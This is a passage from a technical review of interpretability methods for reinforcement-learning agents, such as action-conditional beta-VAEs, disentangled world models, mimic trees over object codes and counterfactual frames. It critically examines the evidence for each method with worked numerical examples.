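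The unusual step is adding the action to particular latents. An ordinary beta-VAE may encode the paddle in latent 1, in latent 4 or across both, because nothing in its training ties the paddle to a particular latent. Here the researcher decides in advance to pair latent 1 with the first entry of the action vector. This pairing is the kind of extra information that can get round the impossibility theorem, although the preprint doesn't prove that it does. Yang and colleagues expect the first $m$ latents to represent what the agent controls and the rest to represent everything else in the scene.

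### Results on shapes, games and robots

The only disentanglement scores come from an environment built on dSprites. Each image contains a heart and a square. The square takes a new random size, rotation and position at every step. A vector of four actions controls the heart's horizontal movement, vertical movement, size and rotation. The experimenters chose these actions at random, so the scores don't measure how a reward-seeking policy affects the code.

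Yang and colleagues trained four models with ten latents each and scored them with two of the three DCI measures.

| Model | β | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 0.120 | 0.155 |
| Beta-VAE | 20 | 0.133 | 0.231 |
| Action-conditional VAE | 1 | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| Action-conditional beta-VAE | 20 | 0.390 | 0.405 |

Raising beta from 1 to 20 improves disentanglement by 0.157 with actions, but by only 0.013 without them. Most of the benefit of a higher beta seems to depend on the actions, though even the best code is still far from having one factor per latent.

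The comparison puts the two models without actions at a disadvantage. All four models had to predict the next frame, but these two had no information about which way the heart would move. Yang and colleagues note that their predictions were blurred and attribute their low scores partly to the blur. The preprint doesn't include a model whose decoder receives the action as a separate input, without adding it to any latent. Such a model would show how much of the gain comes from better prediction and how much from assigning actions to latents. The preprint also gives one average per model, with no spread over random seeds, although seeds had a large effect on such scores in the experiment by Locatello and colleagues.

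The evidence from the Atari games is visual. The code for Breakout has five latents, four of which receive actions. Yang and colleagues report that traversing those four changes features such as the paddle's movement, while the fifth covers the surroundings, "such as bricks and the scoreboard". They don't mention the ball. One number can hardly describe the ball, the wall and the score, so if the policy follows the ball, the ball's position probably has to share a latent with something else. Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, has 18 actions and 20 latents, which leaves two latents for the enemies and everything else the player doesn't control. Space Invaders also has 20 latents but only six actions, which leaves 14.

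The remaining experiments use four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each observation is a list of numbers describing the robot's body. Half of each robot's latents receive actions. Heatmaps show how much each number in the next state varies as one latent changes. The next state varied more with the latents that receive actions, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the model has separated action-dependent features. They concede that these features are harder to interpret than in the other environments, probably because turning one joint affects the whole body.

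### What a traversal of an action latent shows

One would expect larger variation even if the encoder put nothing useful in the action latents. The decoder has to respond to the action to predict the next state, and it receives the action only through those latents. Changing one of them by hand therefore affects the decoder like a change of action.

For example, suppose the paddle's position $p$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 pixels, and an action $a$ of −1, 0 or 1 moves it by 4 pixels. A linear decoder has to place the paddle at $p + 4a$ with a standard error of 1 pixel, and latent 1 receives the action.

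Yang and colleagues hope that latent 1 will also hold the paddle's position. Since one unit of action equals 4 pixels, the encoder has to set $\mu_1 = p/4$, and the decoder multiplies the result by 4. The means then have a variance of 25, far wider than the prior, and the noise must be $\sigma_1 = 0.25$. The average KL penalty is

$$\tfrac12\left(25 + 0.0625 - 1 - \ln 0.0625\right) \approx 13.4 \text{ nats}.$$

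Alternatively, the encoder can put the position in latent 2, with $\mu_2 = p/20$, and set $\mu_1 = 0$ for every frame. The decoder draws the paddle at $20 z_2 + 4(z_1 + a)$. If each latent contributes half the permitted error variance, latent 2 uses 3.3 nats and latent 1 uses 1.2, about 4.6 in total. The prediction is equally accurate, so the objective strongly favours this arrangement.

In this arrangement, latent 1 has the same mean and standard deviation in every frame, so the policy receives two constants from it and can't base any decision on them. But traversing latent 1 from −2 to 2 moves the drawn paddle from 8 pixels left of its position to 8 pixels right, just as a latent for "move the paddle" should. Checking for collapse wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the latent has a rate of 1.2 nats despite carrying no information about the frame. The rate is above zero because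 the encoder must keep its noise low enough for the decoder to detect the action.

In the preprint's figures for Seaquest and Space Invaders, Yang and colleagues enlarged the area around the player's character because each action moves it so little, which fits this account. If a latent encoded the character's position, varying it should be able to move the character across the screen. The small movements suggest that the traversal instead reproduces the effect of an action, although traversing only a narrow range of values could also produce them.

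A trained policy may not settle on this solution, since rewards also shape the encoder. Training on reward could put information about the ball into the mean of an action latent, where it would slightly distort the predicted picture, or into the standard deviations, which the policy receives but a traversal never varies. Suppose the encoder sets $\sigma = 0.5$ instead of 1 for one latent whenever the ball is on the left. This adds 0.32 nats to the penalty, which lowers the total objective by about 0.003, a very small loss if the signal helps the policy win points. The ball would then affect the action through a standard deviation that none of the pictures represent.

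Yang and colleagues reason that traversing $z_i$ is almost the same as traversing $\mu_i$, and that the decoder's picture should therefore predict what the policy will do when $\mu_i$ changes. The premise is reasonable for the decoder, but the training objective never compares the policy's response to a changed mean with the decoder's picture. The decoder learns from actions the policy took when given unedited codes. One could easily test the claim by changing $\mu_i$ in a few thousand Breakout frames, recording how the probability of each action changes, and counting how often the paddle in the decoder's picture moves the same way. The preprint doesn't report this test for any game.

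Even a good result would explain only part of the decision. If a latent's value rises whenever the policy is about to move left, a person can see what the policy is about to do. To understand why, they would still need to know what in the frame raised the latent, for example that the ball was to the left of the paddle.

### Making a half-cheetah do a back-flip

The experiments on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to run, give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues changed the means that the policy receives and watched the robot in the simulator, so the results did not depend on the decoder. They varied one action latent at a time between −5 and 5 while holding the others at zero. Each latent produced a recognisable component of movement, such as spreading or gathering the legs. They then controlled the first two latents by hand to make the robot do a back-flip, which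 it had not learned through reward.

The policy responds to these latents, and a person worked out how to use them, which meets part of the requirement for reliance. However, the back-flip is a single demonstration. The preprint doesn't report the number of attempts or try the same procedure on an ordinary policy. Almost any network will move its robot if someone forces two hidden units to large values, and a patient experimenter might get a back-flip that way too. A comparison would need to test whether people can find and combine the movements faster with the action-conditional code than with ordinary activations.

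The edits were also extreme. A value of 5 lies five standard deviations from the prior's mean, although an encoder under a weak penalty may use a wider range than the prior. Setting the other action latents to zero takes the code even further from anything that occurs during running. The robot's response may therefore come from parts of the network that are inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues identified this as a general risk of such interventions. So the experiment is better evidence that a person can steer this policy than that the latents explain how the policy makes the robot run. Making smaller edits during ordinary running, and predicting the joint movements beforehand, would be more informative.

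### Raising beta while reward trains the encoder

Raising beta to make the code more readable can make the policy worse, even though a higher beta improved the scores on dSprites. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found this in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*. They were studying why agents learn so much more slowly from images than from direct measurements of a robot's body, and whether an autoencoder could help, rather than trying to explain policies.

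Their base algorithm is soft actor-critic, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$. It stores up to a million past steps and, because it is off-policy, can keep learning from them after the policy has changed. Yang and colleagues use on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's recent play.

The experiments cover six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. Each observation is a stack of three colour images, each 84 by 84 pixels. Yarats and colleagues ran every agent with ten random seeds and tested it regularly over ten episodes. The table shows the average return of soft actor-critic without an autoencoder.

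| Task | From images | From body measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 645 | 945 |
| Walk on two legs | 33 | 974 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 593 | 981 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 758 | 860 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 121 | 953 |
| Run (half-cheetah) | 366 | 836 |

Yarats and colleagues first kept the two kinds of training separate. They trained a beta-VAE on frames of random play, then trained the actor and critic on its code while keeping the encoder fixed. Next, they updated the beta-VAE every $N$ steps on frames from the improving policy. Performance improved as updates became more frequent, from none at all to one at every step, but even the best agent fell short of one trained on body measurements. They attribute the remaining gap to the lack of any training that adapts the code to the task.

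They then let the actor and critic update the encoder too, as in Yang and colleagues' method, and tuned beta for the best result. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than the one whose encoder learned from images alone.

Further experiments suggested two causes. Lower values of beta made training more stable and improved returns, so Yarats and colleagues blame the random noise in the code. Their actor and critic receive the sampled latents, so the same frame gives them different inputs each time. In the linear paddle example, with a pixel variance of 40, raising beta from 1 to 4 raises the noise variance of the paddle's latent from 0.025 to 0.1. This noise is especially a problem for the critic, which learns partly from its own estimates for the next step, because both the estimate and its target fluctuate.

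The other cause is the actor's influence on the encoder. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic gives high values. Because the two networks share convolutional layers, training the actor also changes the values it is learning to maximize. Preventing the actor from changing the shared layers improved the results considerably. The encoder can still learn about the task from the critic, whose action values determine what the actor should do.

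Raising beta adds noise, but it also removes information, such as the ball's position in the linear example. Giving the policy the means instead of the samples would avoid the noise but wouldn't restore the ball's position. Yarats and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from each. Passing the means to the policy would allow a higher beta if noise is the whole problem, but it wouldn't be enough if lost information also contributes.

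### Replacing the beta-VAE with a plain code

The solution adopted by Yarats and colleagues, SAC+AE, removes the noise entirely. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, and the same image always gives the same code. Training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(o_t|z_t) + \lambda_z\|z_t\|^2 + \lambda_\theta\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights. The penalties keep the code and the weights small, with $\lambda_z = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda_\theta = 10^{-7}$. The critic can change the encoder, but the actor can't. On the six tasks, the agent did about as well as PlaNet and SLAC, two more complicated methods that learn to predict future observations. It did much better than they did when coloured balls bounced around in the background.

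This remedy stabilises joint training, but it also removes the independent noise that, according to Rolínek and colleagues, makes a VAE's latents line up with factors. That noise is the main known reason to expect separate factors, so losing it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a readable code. The penalty on the code depends only on the squared length of $z_t$, which stays the same if the code is rotated, and a decoder with a linear first layer can undo the rotation without increasing the sum of its squared weights. A function that bounds each of the 50 numbers separately does break this symmetry, but it has no obvious connection with the factors of the scene.

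The code does contain useful information. For the running robot, Yarats and colleagues trained linear models to recover 8 positions and 9 velocities from the frozen code. The estimates followed the true values closely, much more so than those from an agent trained without reconstruction. Someone with access to the simulator's variables could therefore find directions in the code that correspond to joint angles. These directions may combine many of the 50 latents, though, and finding them requires labels that a beta-VAE was supposed to make unnecessary. As with any probe, a good fit wouldn't prove that the policy uses these directions.

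Yarats and colleagues also trained the decoder to output the factors themselves, in this case the robot's body measurements, instead of an image. This helped less than they had hoped and reduced performance on the ball-in-cup task, so training on exactly the right variables didn't reliably produce a better policy. The team suspects that a handful of target numbers provides too weak a signal to train a large image encoder.

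These results mean that, in joint training, changing beta changes the policy as well as the explanation. If the new policy plays worse, a readable account of it is of limited use to someone who wanted to understand the better one. The results don't rule out that a high beta could work in some designs.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Yang and colleagues used a beta of 10 for Atari games without reporting instability, but their setup differs from the one that failed. Their policy receives the means and standard deviations, so it avoids the sampling noise. The VAE objective has a weight of 0.001, which limits how far it can pull the encoder away from features that help the policy earn reward. They also train on-policy, which avoids learning from old experience, one of the sources of instability that Yarats and colleagues list. The effect of beta also depends on the decoder and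 image size, so a beta of 10 in one setup may be weaker than a beta of 1 in another.

On-policy training doesn't guarantee that VAE reconstruction is harmless, however. Yarats and colleagues recount that Shelhamer and colleagues, in 2016, trained Atari agents on-policy with several additional objectives and found that VAE reconstruction damaged learning. The preprint by Yang and colleagues also conflicts less with such findings than it seems to, because it reports no game scores, doesn't compare its policies with ones trained without the VAE, and doesn't show how returns change with beta. The decoder's pictures could look good while the policy plays worse than it would have without the VAE.

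The small weight, $\alpha = 0.001$, protects the policy but weakens the claim of transparency, because most of the encoder's training signal can then come from reward, which doesn't favour readable latents. A larger weight would make the pictures a better guide to the code but would be more likely to harm the policy. Neither paper plots return, disentanglement and the policy's response to edited latents against $\alpha$ and beta. Such a plot would show whether any setting does well on all three.

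### World models with separated latents

More recent work has moved towards world models, networks that predict the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can learn or plan using those predictions. In many of these systems, training the policy does not change the code, which avoids one of the problems that Yarats and colleagues found.

In *Disentangled World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with robot videos that have no recorded actions or rewards. They train a beta-VAE with 20 latents as part of a video-prediction model. A second model then learns a new task, with a penalty that keeps its latents close to those of the first. This second model also learns to predict rewards, so the task can influence the code. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences, but training them doesn't change the model.

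As usual, too small a beta left the latents entangled, and too large a beta worsened both reconstructions and returns. Wang and colleagues settled on 0.015. On the normalised measure that Higgins and colleagues proposed, this is about 400 times smaller than their lowest setting, assuming 64-by-64-pixel colour images. Differences in the decoder's assumed noise could explain some of that gap, and the model also has a second KL penalty with a weight of 1. Still, the value is not evidence that a control system can tolerate a strong beta.

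A modest penalty helped performance, since removing it from both stages slowed learning. The full system reached a return of 817 on the half-cheetah task, against 662 for DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent. Wang and colleagues call the system interpretable, but their evidence is again a set of traversals. The actor receives a state computed from the 20 latents and the model's memory of earlier frames, rather than the latents themselves. A clean traversal is therefore weak evidence of how the actor will respond, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that response by changing a latent and recording the action.

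Researchers have also continued to separate controllable from uncontrollable features. *DWM* (2026) trains a world model with separate targets for changes that depend on the action and changes that don't, and constrains the two to be perpendicular. The paper reports benefits in prediction and planning.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), a workshop submission, applies a similar idea to a much larger model, with 350 million parameters. A frozen encoder turns each frame into 4,096 numbers. Four small networks re-encode these numbers as four equal groups, divided by whether the content is controllable and whether it matters for reward. Only the networks for the two controllable groups receive the agent's last action. A reward predictor receives only the two reward-relevant groups, and a decoder is trained to recover the original 4,096 numbers from all four. Jha and colleagues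 then train the existing world model to predict the new code. The agent plans by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

Planning with the new code averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the original model, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. On six altered versions of familiar tasks, with a new background, object or maze, the new code scored 0.307 and the original model 0.246. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in four new environments.

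Jha and colleagues also include a control that uses the same world model and the same amount of extra training, but without the four groups. The action-conditional beta-VAE lacked this kind of control. The benefit of the groups varies by task. When the agent had to turn an object with a finger, the grouped code scored 0.237 and the control scored 0.108. In one of the mazes, the control did better, scoring 0.721 while the grouped code scored 0.569.

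The groups' names may not match what the groups encode. All four networks receive the whole frame, which already shows the result of the last action, so the uncontrollable groups can encode the robot's arm even though they aren't given the action. Similarly, the reward predictor encourages two groups to contain what matters for reward, but doesn't keep other content out. Jha and colleagues tested whether other content gets in by changing only the background of a scene, and most of the change in the code stayed outside the reward-relevant groups. This is better evidence for a label than a traversal is, because it tests the encoder.

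The plans may still depend on groups that are not reward-relevant. The reward predictor that scores the plans is separate from the one that shapes the groups, and it can use information from all four. A background stored in a supposedly irrelevant group could therefore change which actions the agent chooses. One could test for this by replacing the irrelevant groups with those from another scene and checking whether the plan stays the same.

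*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the planning algorithm uses only the controllable part of the code. This design guarantees one part of the explanation, that the uncontrollable latents don't affect the plan once the encoder has produced the code. The restriction wouldn't suit every task. In Breakout, the paddle is controllable and the ball mostly isn't, so a planner limited to the controllable latents would have the paddle's position but lack the information about the ball that it needs to choose a move.

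## Explaining a trained policy with a separately learned code

In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues propose Represent And Mimic, a framework that explains a trained policy by fitting a tree to a separately learned code. The trees are compact and fit well, but a good fit is little indication of whether a second run would produce the same explanation.

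### An object code that depends on action and reward

The encoder, IMONet, first divides the frame into objects. An attention network produces $K$ masks, each marking the pixels of one object, and a conditional VAE encodes each masked part separately. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird between pillars, the three masks cover the background, the pillars and the bird. Each object has 16 latents, so 48 numbers represent a frame of 49,152 pixel values. $Z_{3,1}$ is the first latent of the third object, the bird.

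Following the identifiable VAE, IMONet replaces the usual fixed prior with one that depends on the action $a$ and the reward $r$:

$$p(z|a,r)=\prod_d p(z_d|a,r),$$

where each factor is a normal distribution. Leaving out the averages over samples, training maximises

$$\log\sum_k m_k\,p(s|z_k)-\beta\sum_k D_{KL}\big(q(z_k|s,a,r,m_k)\,\|\,p(z_k|a,r)\big)-\lambda\sum_k D_{KL}\big(q(m_k|s,a,r)\,\|\,p(m_k|z_k)\big).$$

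The first term rewards reconstruction from the masked parts, and the second is the usual penalty with the new prior. The last term keeps each mask $m_k$ close to the one the decoder rebuilds from the object's latents. Liu and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so they don't rely on a high beta to separate the factors.

The conditioning may be too coarse to guarantee much, because Flappy Bird provides little of the variety that the theory requires. The game's two actions and three possible rewards give at most six combinations to distinguish 48 latents.

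Traversals suggest that $Z_{3,1}$ captures the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. This distance is useful for playing the game, but it is a relation between two objects, like the difference between ball and paddle in the earlier examples. A single latent may be able to represent it because the third mask includes part of a pillar as well as the bird.

### Choosing a small tree

The tree predicts the advantage of an action, $y = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Liu and colleagues want a tree $\Phi$ that retains information about the advantages $Y$ but as little as possible about the inputs $X$:

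$$\max\; I(\Phi;Y)-\lambda I(\Phi;X).$$

They derive a lower bound on this objective that splits into a VAE objective for the code and a description length for the tree. The tree's part amounts to minimising $L_q+\lambda L_p$. Here $L_q$ is the logarithm of the variance that remains within the leaves, and $L_p$ is the number of bits needed to write down the tree's structure. For a tree with $L$ splits,

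$$L_p \approx \log_2\frac{(2L-1)^2}{L^{3/2}(L-1)^{1/2}}+(2L-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{L}{2L-1}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a biased coin. For large trees this is close to $2L+1$ bits, or about 123 bits for 62 leaves and 2,013 for 1,007. An extra split is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the logarithm of the remaining variance by more than about $2\lambda$.

This measure depends only on the number of splits, so a split on a latent that nobody can name adds as much as a split on the bird's height. It also leaves out the encoder and decoder, although a person needs both to connect the tree with the screen.

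Ordinary tree-building algorithms are greedy: at each step, they choose the split that most reduces the variance immediately. This can fail when two latents matter only in combination. Suppose the advantage is 1 when two independent, symmetric latents have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. Splitting on the sign of either latent alone does not reduce the variance, but splitting on both removes it.

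Represent And Mimic looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the search is a partially built mimic tree, and each branch is a possible next split. The search repeatedly follows the branch that maximises

$$Q(J,f)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log(m-1)}{N(J,f)+1}},$$

where $m$ is the number of the current trial, $Q(J,f)$ is the average score of earlier trials that added split $f$ to partial tree $J$, and $N(J,f)$ is how many there were. The second term favours splits that the search has rarely tried. At the end of each path, the program scores the tree by $-L_q-\lambda L_p$, adds new candidate splits and updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of trials it adopts the most-visited split and continues from there.

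### Matching latents across training runs

Any explanation based on a VAE's code may change if the code changes between training runs. The simplest change is a reordering. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) gives the example of a beta-VAE that puts a digit's identity in dimension 3 in one run and dimension 5 in another. Reordering is harmless if researchers match the latents before comparing them.

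Liu and colleagues measure consistency with the mean correlation coefficient. They train two encoders of the same design separately and correlate each latent in one with each latent in the other. They then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest overall correlation and average the correlations over the pairs. A score of 1 means that each latent has an exact counterpart, apart from shifting and rescaling. Rotating two independent latents of equal variance by 45 degrees gives a score of 0.71, so the score can be fairly high even when the latents are thoroughly mixed.

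They ran this test on Flappy Bird and two Atari shooting games, Space Invaders and Assault, with three independent runs. The plain VAE showed no evidence of identifiability on any of the games. Adding object masks improved consistency, as did conditioning on action and reward. In a smaller demonstration on Flappy Bird, traversals of two VAEs with five latents each showed that the two models had divided the same scene differently.

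The result for plain VAEs extends the earlier findings about random seeds to game frames, and it doesn't require knowing the true factors. But two encoders can agree and both be wrong. For example, if skilled play keeps the bird near the gap, both may learn the same mixture of the bird's height and the gap's height.

Conditioning can also raise the score through latents that carry no information about the frame beyond the action. Suppose a latent has collapsed onto the conditional prior, whose mean depends on which of two actions the agent took. Its mean correlates perfectly, apart from sign, with the mean of any similar latent in the other run, because both have only two values and switch together. Calculating the correlations separately for each combination of action and reward would remove this effect. This effect can't explain the benefit of the masks, which also improved consistency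 without conditioning.

### Two explanations of one policy

Liu and colleagues warn that the same procedure can return many different causal relations if the code is unidentifiable. This could happen even when those relations have equal fidelity. For example, let $h$ be the bird's height and $g$ the height of the gap between the pillars, where $h$ and $g$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the advantage of moving down is $h-g$, so the policy gives both heights equal weight.

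Two training runs produce these codes, which are rotations of $(h,g)$, up to the sign and order of the latents:

| | One latent | The other latent |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.92h − 0.38g | 0.38h + 0.92g |
| Run B | 0.38h − 0.92g | 0.92h + 0.38g |

If nothing in the encoder or the images favours a particular rotation, both codes fit the frames equally well. In each run, the best first split is on the latent in the first column and accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in the advantage. Traversing that latent mostly moves the bird in run A, so a researcher would probably label it "bird height", but in run B it mostly moves the gap. The bird would therefore appear to be the main influence on the policy in the explanation from run A, and the gap in the explanation from run B.

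Larger trees don't resolve the conflict. Replacing $h$ with $-g$ and $g$ with $-h$ turns one code into the other, apart from signs, and leaves the advantage unchanged, so every tree for run A has a counterpart for run B with the same size and fidelity. A perfectly separated code would do worse with the smallest trees, because a single split on either height accounts for only 32 per cent of the variance, so choosing the run with the best small tree would favour a mixed code.

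### Fidelity and size on three games

Liu and colleagues compared trees on 50,000 frames per game, using 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation and testing. They measured fidelity by variance reduction, the amount by which the tree's splits reduce the variance of the advantages. The values depend on the scale of the advantages, so they are comparable only within a game. CART and M5 are standard tree-building algorithms. Each cell gives the variance reduction and then the number of leaves.

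| Tree and input | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, pixels | 0.0851; 1,007 | 0.0496; 705 | 0.0479; 642 |
| M5, pixels | 0.0959; 1,144 | 0.0454; 1,558 | 0.0437; 1,605 |
| CART, plain VAE | 0.0725; 212 | 0.0399; 507 | 0.0515; 448 |
| CART, IMONet | 0.0823; 204 | 0.0521; 375 | 0.0567; 315 |
| Tree search, plain VAE | 0.0783; 61 | 0.0482; 85 | 0.0658; 85 |
| Tree search, IMONet | 0.0853; 62 | 0.0537; 76 | 0.0753; 83 |

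In Flappy Bird, the full method matches CART on pixels with about a sixteenth of the leaves. Most of this saving doesn't depend on a consistent code. CART's tree has 1,007 leaves on pixels, 212 on the plain VAE's code, and 204 on IMONet's. Replacing CART with the tree search reduces both the VAE and IMONet trees to about 60 leaves.

The tree search on a plain VAE also reaches 92 per cent of the full method's variance reduction in Flappy Bird, 90 per cent in Space Invaders and 87 per cent in Assault. Yet the plain VAE is the encoder that failed the consistency test. A researcher who looked only at the mimic scores would see a slightly less accurate tree and would not learn that retraining the encoder might change which features appear in it.

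The difference in Flappy Bird may be due to chance. Over five runs, the variance reduction has a standard deviation of about 0.007 for both methods, which is as large as the gap between them. In Assault, the gap is smaller than either method's standard deviation. The gap is clearly larger than the usual variation between runs only in Space Invaders.

Latent codes also lose some relevant information. In Flappy Bird, the M5 tree on pixels had a higher variance reduction than any tree on latents, although its 1,144 leaves make it too large to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that some latent features don't distinguish states with different action values. Liu and colleagues measure the tree's errors in predicting advantages rather than how often it would choose the policy's action. A tree can predict advantages accurately on average and still pick the wrong action when two actions have nearly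 equal advantages.

### Setting a latent to zero

Represent And Mimic includes a way to test a latent on the original agent. One path through the Flappy Bird tree gives the action "down" an advantage of 0.23 when $Z_{3,1}$ is at least 0.12 and $Z_{3,4}$ is at least 0.71. To find out what $Z_{3,1}$ contributes, Liu and colleagues carry out the intervention $do(Z_{3,1}=0)$:

1. They set $Z_{3,1}$ to zero in the code of every frame and keep the other latents.
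2. The decoder turns the edited codes into images.
3. The original agent receives those images and calculates new advantages.
4. The tree sorts the edited cases again, without its splits on $Z_{3,1}$, and predicts from the new advantages.

The prediction for this path fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This is better evidence than a traversal or a mimic score because the third step includes the agent's response to changed images.

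However, the two numbers differ in more than the value of $Z_{3,1}$, because the 0.23 comes from real frames and the 0.11 from decoded ones. The comparison lacks a baseline from frames decoded from unedited codes.

Removing the splits on $Z_{3,1}$ also changes which frames belong to the path. Suppose the agent ignores $Z_{3,1}$, and half the frames on the new path have an advantage of 0.23, while the other half, which the old tree sent elsewhere, have −0.01. Their average is 0.11, so the prediction would fall just as far even if the agent didn't respond to the edit. To rule this out, an experimenter could follow the same frames before and after the edit, and compare the agent's new advantages with the original tree's predictions for the edited codes. Repeating this comparison for many latents and frames would measure how much the agent relies on the latents, which a single example can't do.

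### Are the latents causes?

Liu and colleagues also interpret the tree's splits as causal relations. They argue that the latents are independent and contain complete information about the state, so no hidden factor links them. A difference in advantage across a split would then be caused by the latent in that split.

IMONet assumes that the latents are independent, but only for a given action and reward. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1 for each action, with a mean of 1 when the bird flaps and −1 when it doesn't. If both actions are equally common, the latents have an overall correlation of 0.5. Conditioning can therefore introduce the dependence that the causal argument excludes.

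Even an independent prior doesn't make the latents independent across real frames. The agent that collected the data followed its trained policy except for a 1 per cent chance of a random action at each step. The data will therefore contain few frames with the bird far from the gap, so a tree's split on the bird's height could reflect the effect of the gap's height, or the reverse. It is also doubtful that the code is complete, because VAEs often lose small objects. If the code omits a bullet in Space Invaders, a split on the ship's position might reflect the agent's response to the bullet.

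The encoder also receives information that the policy didn't have. The agent chooses its action from the frame and receives the reward afterward. IMONet uses both the action and the reward to compute the latents, and the tree receives both again as separate inputs. The tree needs the action because it predicts that action's advantage, but there is no similar reason to include the reward. A split on whether the bird has just crashed might predict the advantage well, but it couldn't describe what the policy used to choose the action.

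This could matter most in Space Invaders and Assault, where the agents estimate only $V$. For such agents, the paper allows the advantage to be calculated as

$$y=r+V(s')-V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The reward is then part of the target as well as an input. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 in 5 per cent of frames and the value estimates anticipate none of these rewards. A single split on the reward would reduce the variance by 0.0475, close to the full method's 0.0537 in Space Invaders. Real value estimates anticipate many rewards, so the actual contribution is probably smaller. But Liu and colleagues describe the trees on pixels as using states and actions, without rewards, so some of the full method's advantage over them may come from this extra input. Repeating the comparison without rewards would show how much.

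They concede that the tree search needs more computation than ordinary tree-building, and that latent features may not have a clear meaning in every game. They don't list the independence assumption or the use of reward among the limitations.

### What practitioners recognised

Liu and colleagues also interviewed 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities about Flappy Bird. The participants saw latent traversals, a saliency map and a tree that highlights important pixels, called super-pixels, but were not told which method was new. All 12 recognised what the latents represented, seven recognised the features in the saliency map, and four recognised those in the super-pixels. Ten preferred the tree based on latents, and the other two preferred the saliency map.

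This is good evidence that people could interpret these traversals, but the questions were multiple choice, which is easier than naming a latent unaided. Participants could select several features. All 12 chose the distance between bird and pillar, their relative position and the pillar's shape, and seven also chose the bird's location. The earlier experiments by Ross and colleagues are another reason for caution, because people's guesses from traversals were a poor guide to whether a model was disentangled.

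The preference for the latent tree is harder to interpret. Participants ranked the methods knowing from the questionnaire that the latent tree had fewer than 100 nodes and the super-pixel tree more than 1,000. Much of that difference came from the tree search and from using a short code at all, and the interviews didn't include a small tree built on a plain VAE. Participants also didn't have to predict the agent's actions or find a fault in it, so their answers reflect how clear the explanation looked rather than whether it was true of the policy.

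### Summaries of trajectories

A separate code can also condense a long recording of play into a few pictures. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, train a beta-VAE on game frames and group codes that are close in both value and time. They decode the median code of each group into a picture and connect the pictures in chronological order. Users can explore the result as a map or a row of images.

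The method needs only the frames, so it works with any kind of agent. It also depends much less on disentanglement than Represent And Mimic does. Rotating a code leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so clustering by Euclidean distance would find the same groups even if a rotation had entangled the code. But the summary cannot include information that the code leaves out.

Takagi and colleagues tested the summaries with nine people who had a computer science background but no expertise in reinforcement learning. Participants watched a recording and tried to find the matching trajectory among those of six agents, shown either as summaries or as full animations. Across five Atari games, accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the two formats. Most participants found the interface useful and used the row of images more than the map. One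 said that interpreting the clusters took a "mental leap" because so many frames were missing.

Takagi and colleagues conclude that the summaries preserve the important information, but finding no significant difference in a test with nine people is weak support for that. If eight had succeeded with one format and four with the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Matching a summary to a recording also tests whether people can recognise behaviour they have just seen, and doesn't require them to predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

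A code learned this way is easy to overinterpret. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains a separate VAE on the observations of each of five agents. It treats sharp reconstructions as a sign that the agent itself represents the scene well, even though the VAE has no access to the agent's network. An agent that stays in a few simple rooms may produce frames that are easy to reconstruct, even if its own activations represent them poorly.

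### Generated counterfactual frames

Olson, Khanna and colleagues developed the method for generating counterfactual game images in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. The method uses the agent's own activations, so it is more closely connected to the policy than a VAE trained only on frames.

An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers, while another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them. Training discourages the encoder from keeping information that makes this prediction possible. A generator must then rebuild the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it learns to draw the parts of the scene associated with the action. To make a counterfactual, the program finds a small change to the agent's activations that makes another action more likely, then gives the generator the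 resulting action probabilities.

People don't have to name any latents to use the result, but the generator still learns from correlations. If the ship is usually on the left when the agent moves right, the generator may move the ship even if the agent is responding to an enemy.

Small objects were a problem here too. Olson and colleagues reduced it by ignoring pixel errors of up to about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, which keeps thousands of slight background errors from outweighing a missing bullet. Unlike giving the ball extra weight, this doesn't require deciding in advance which objects matter, but bullets still disappeared occasionally.

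Their first user study tested how realistic the frames looked. Thirty people rated Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

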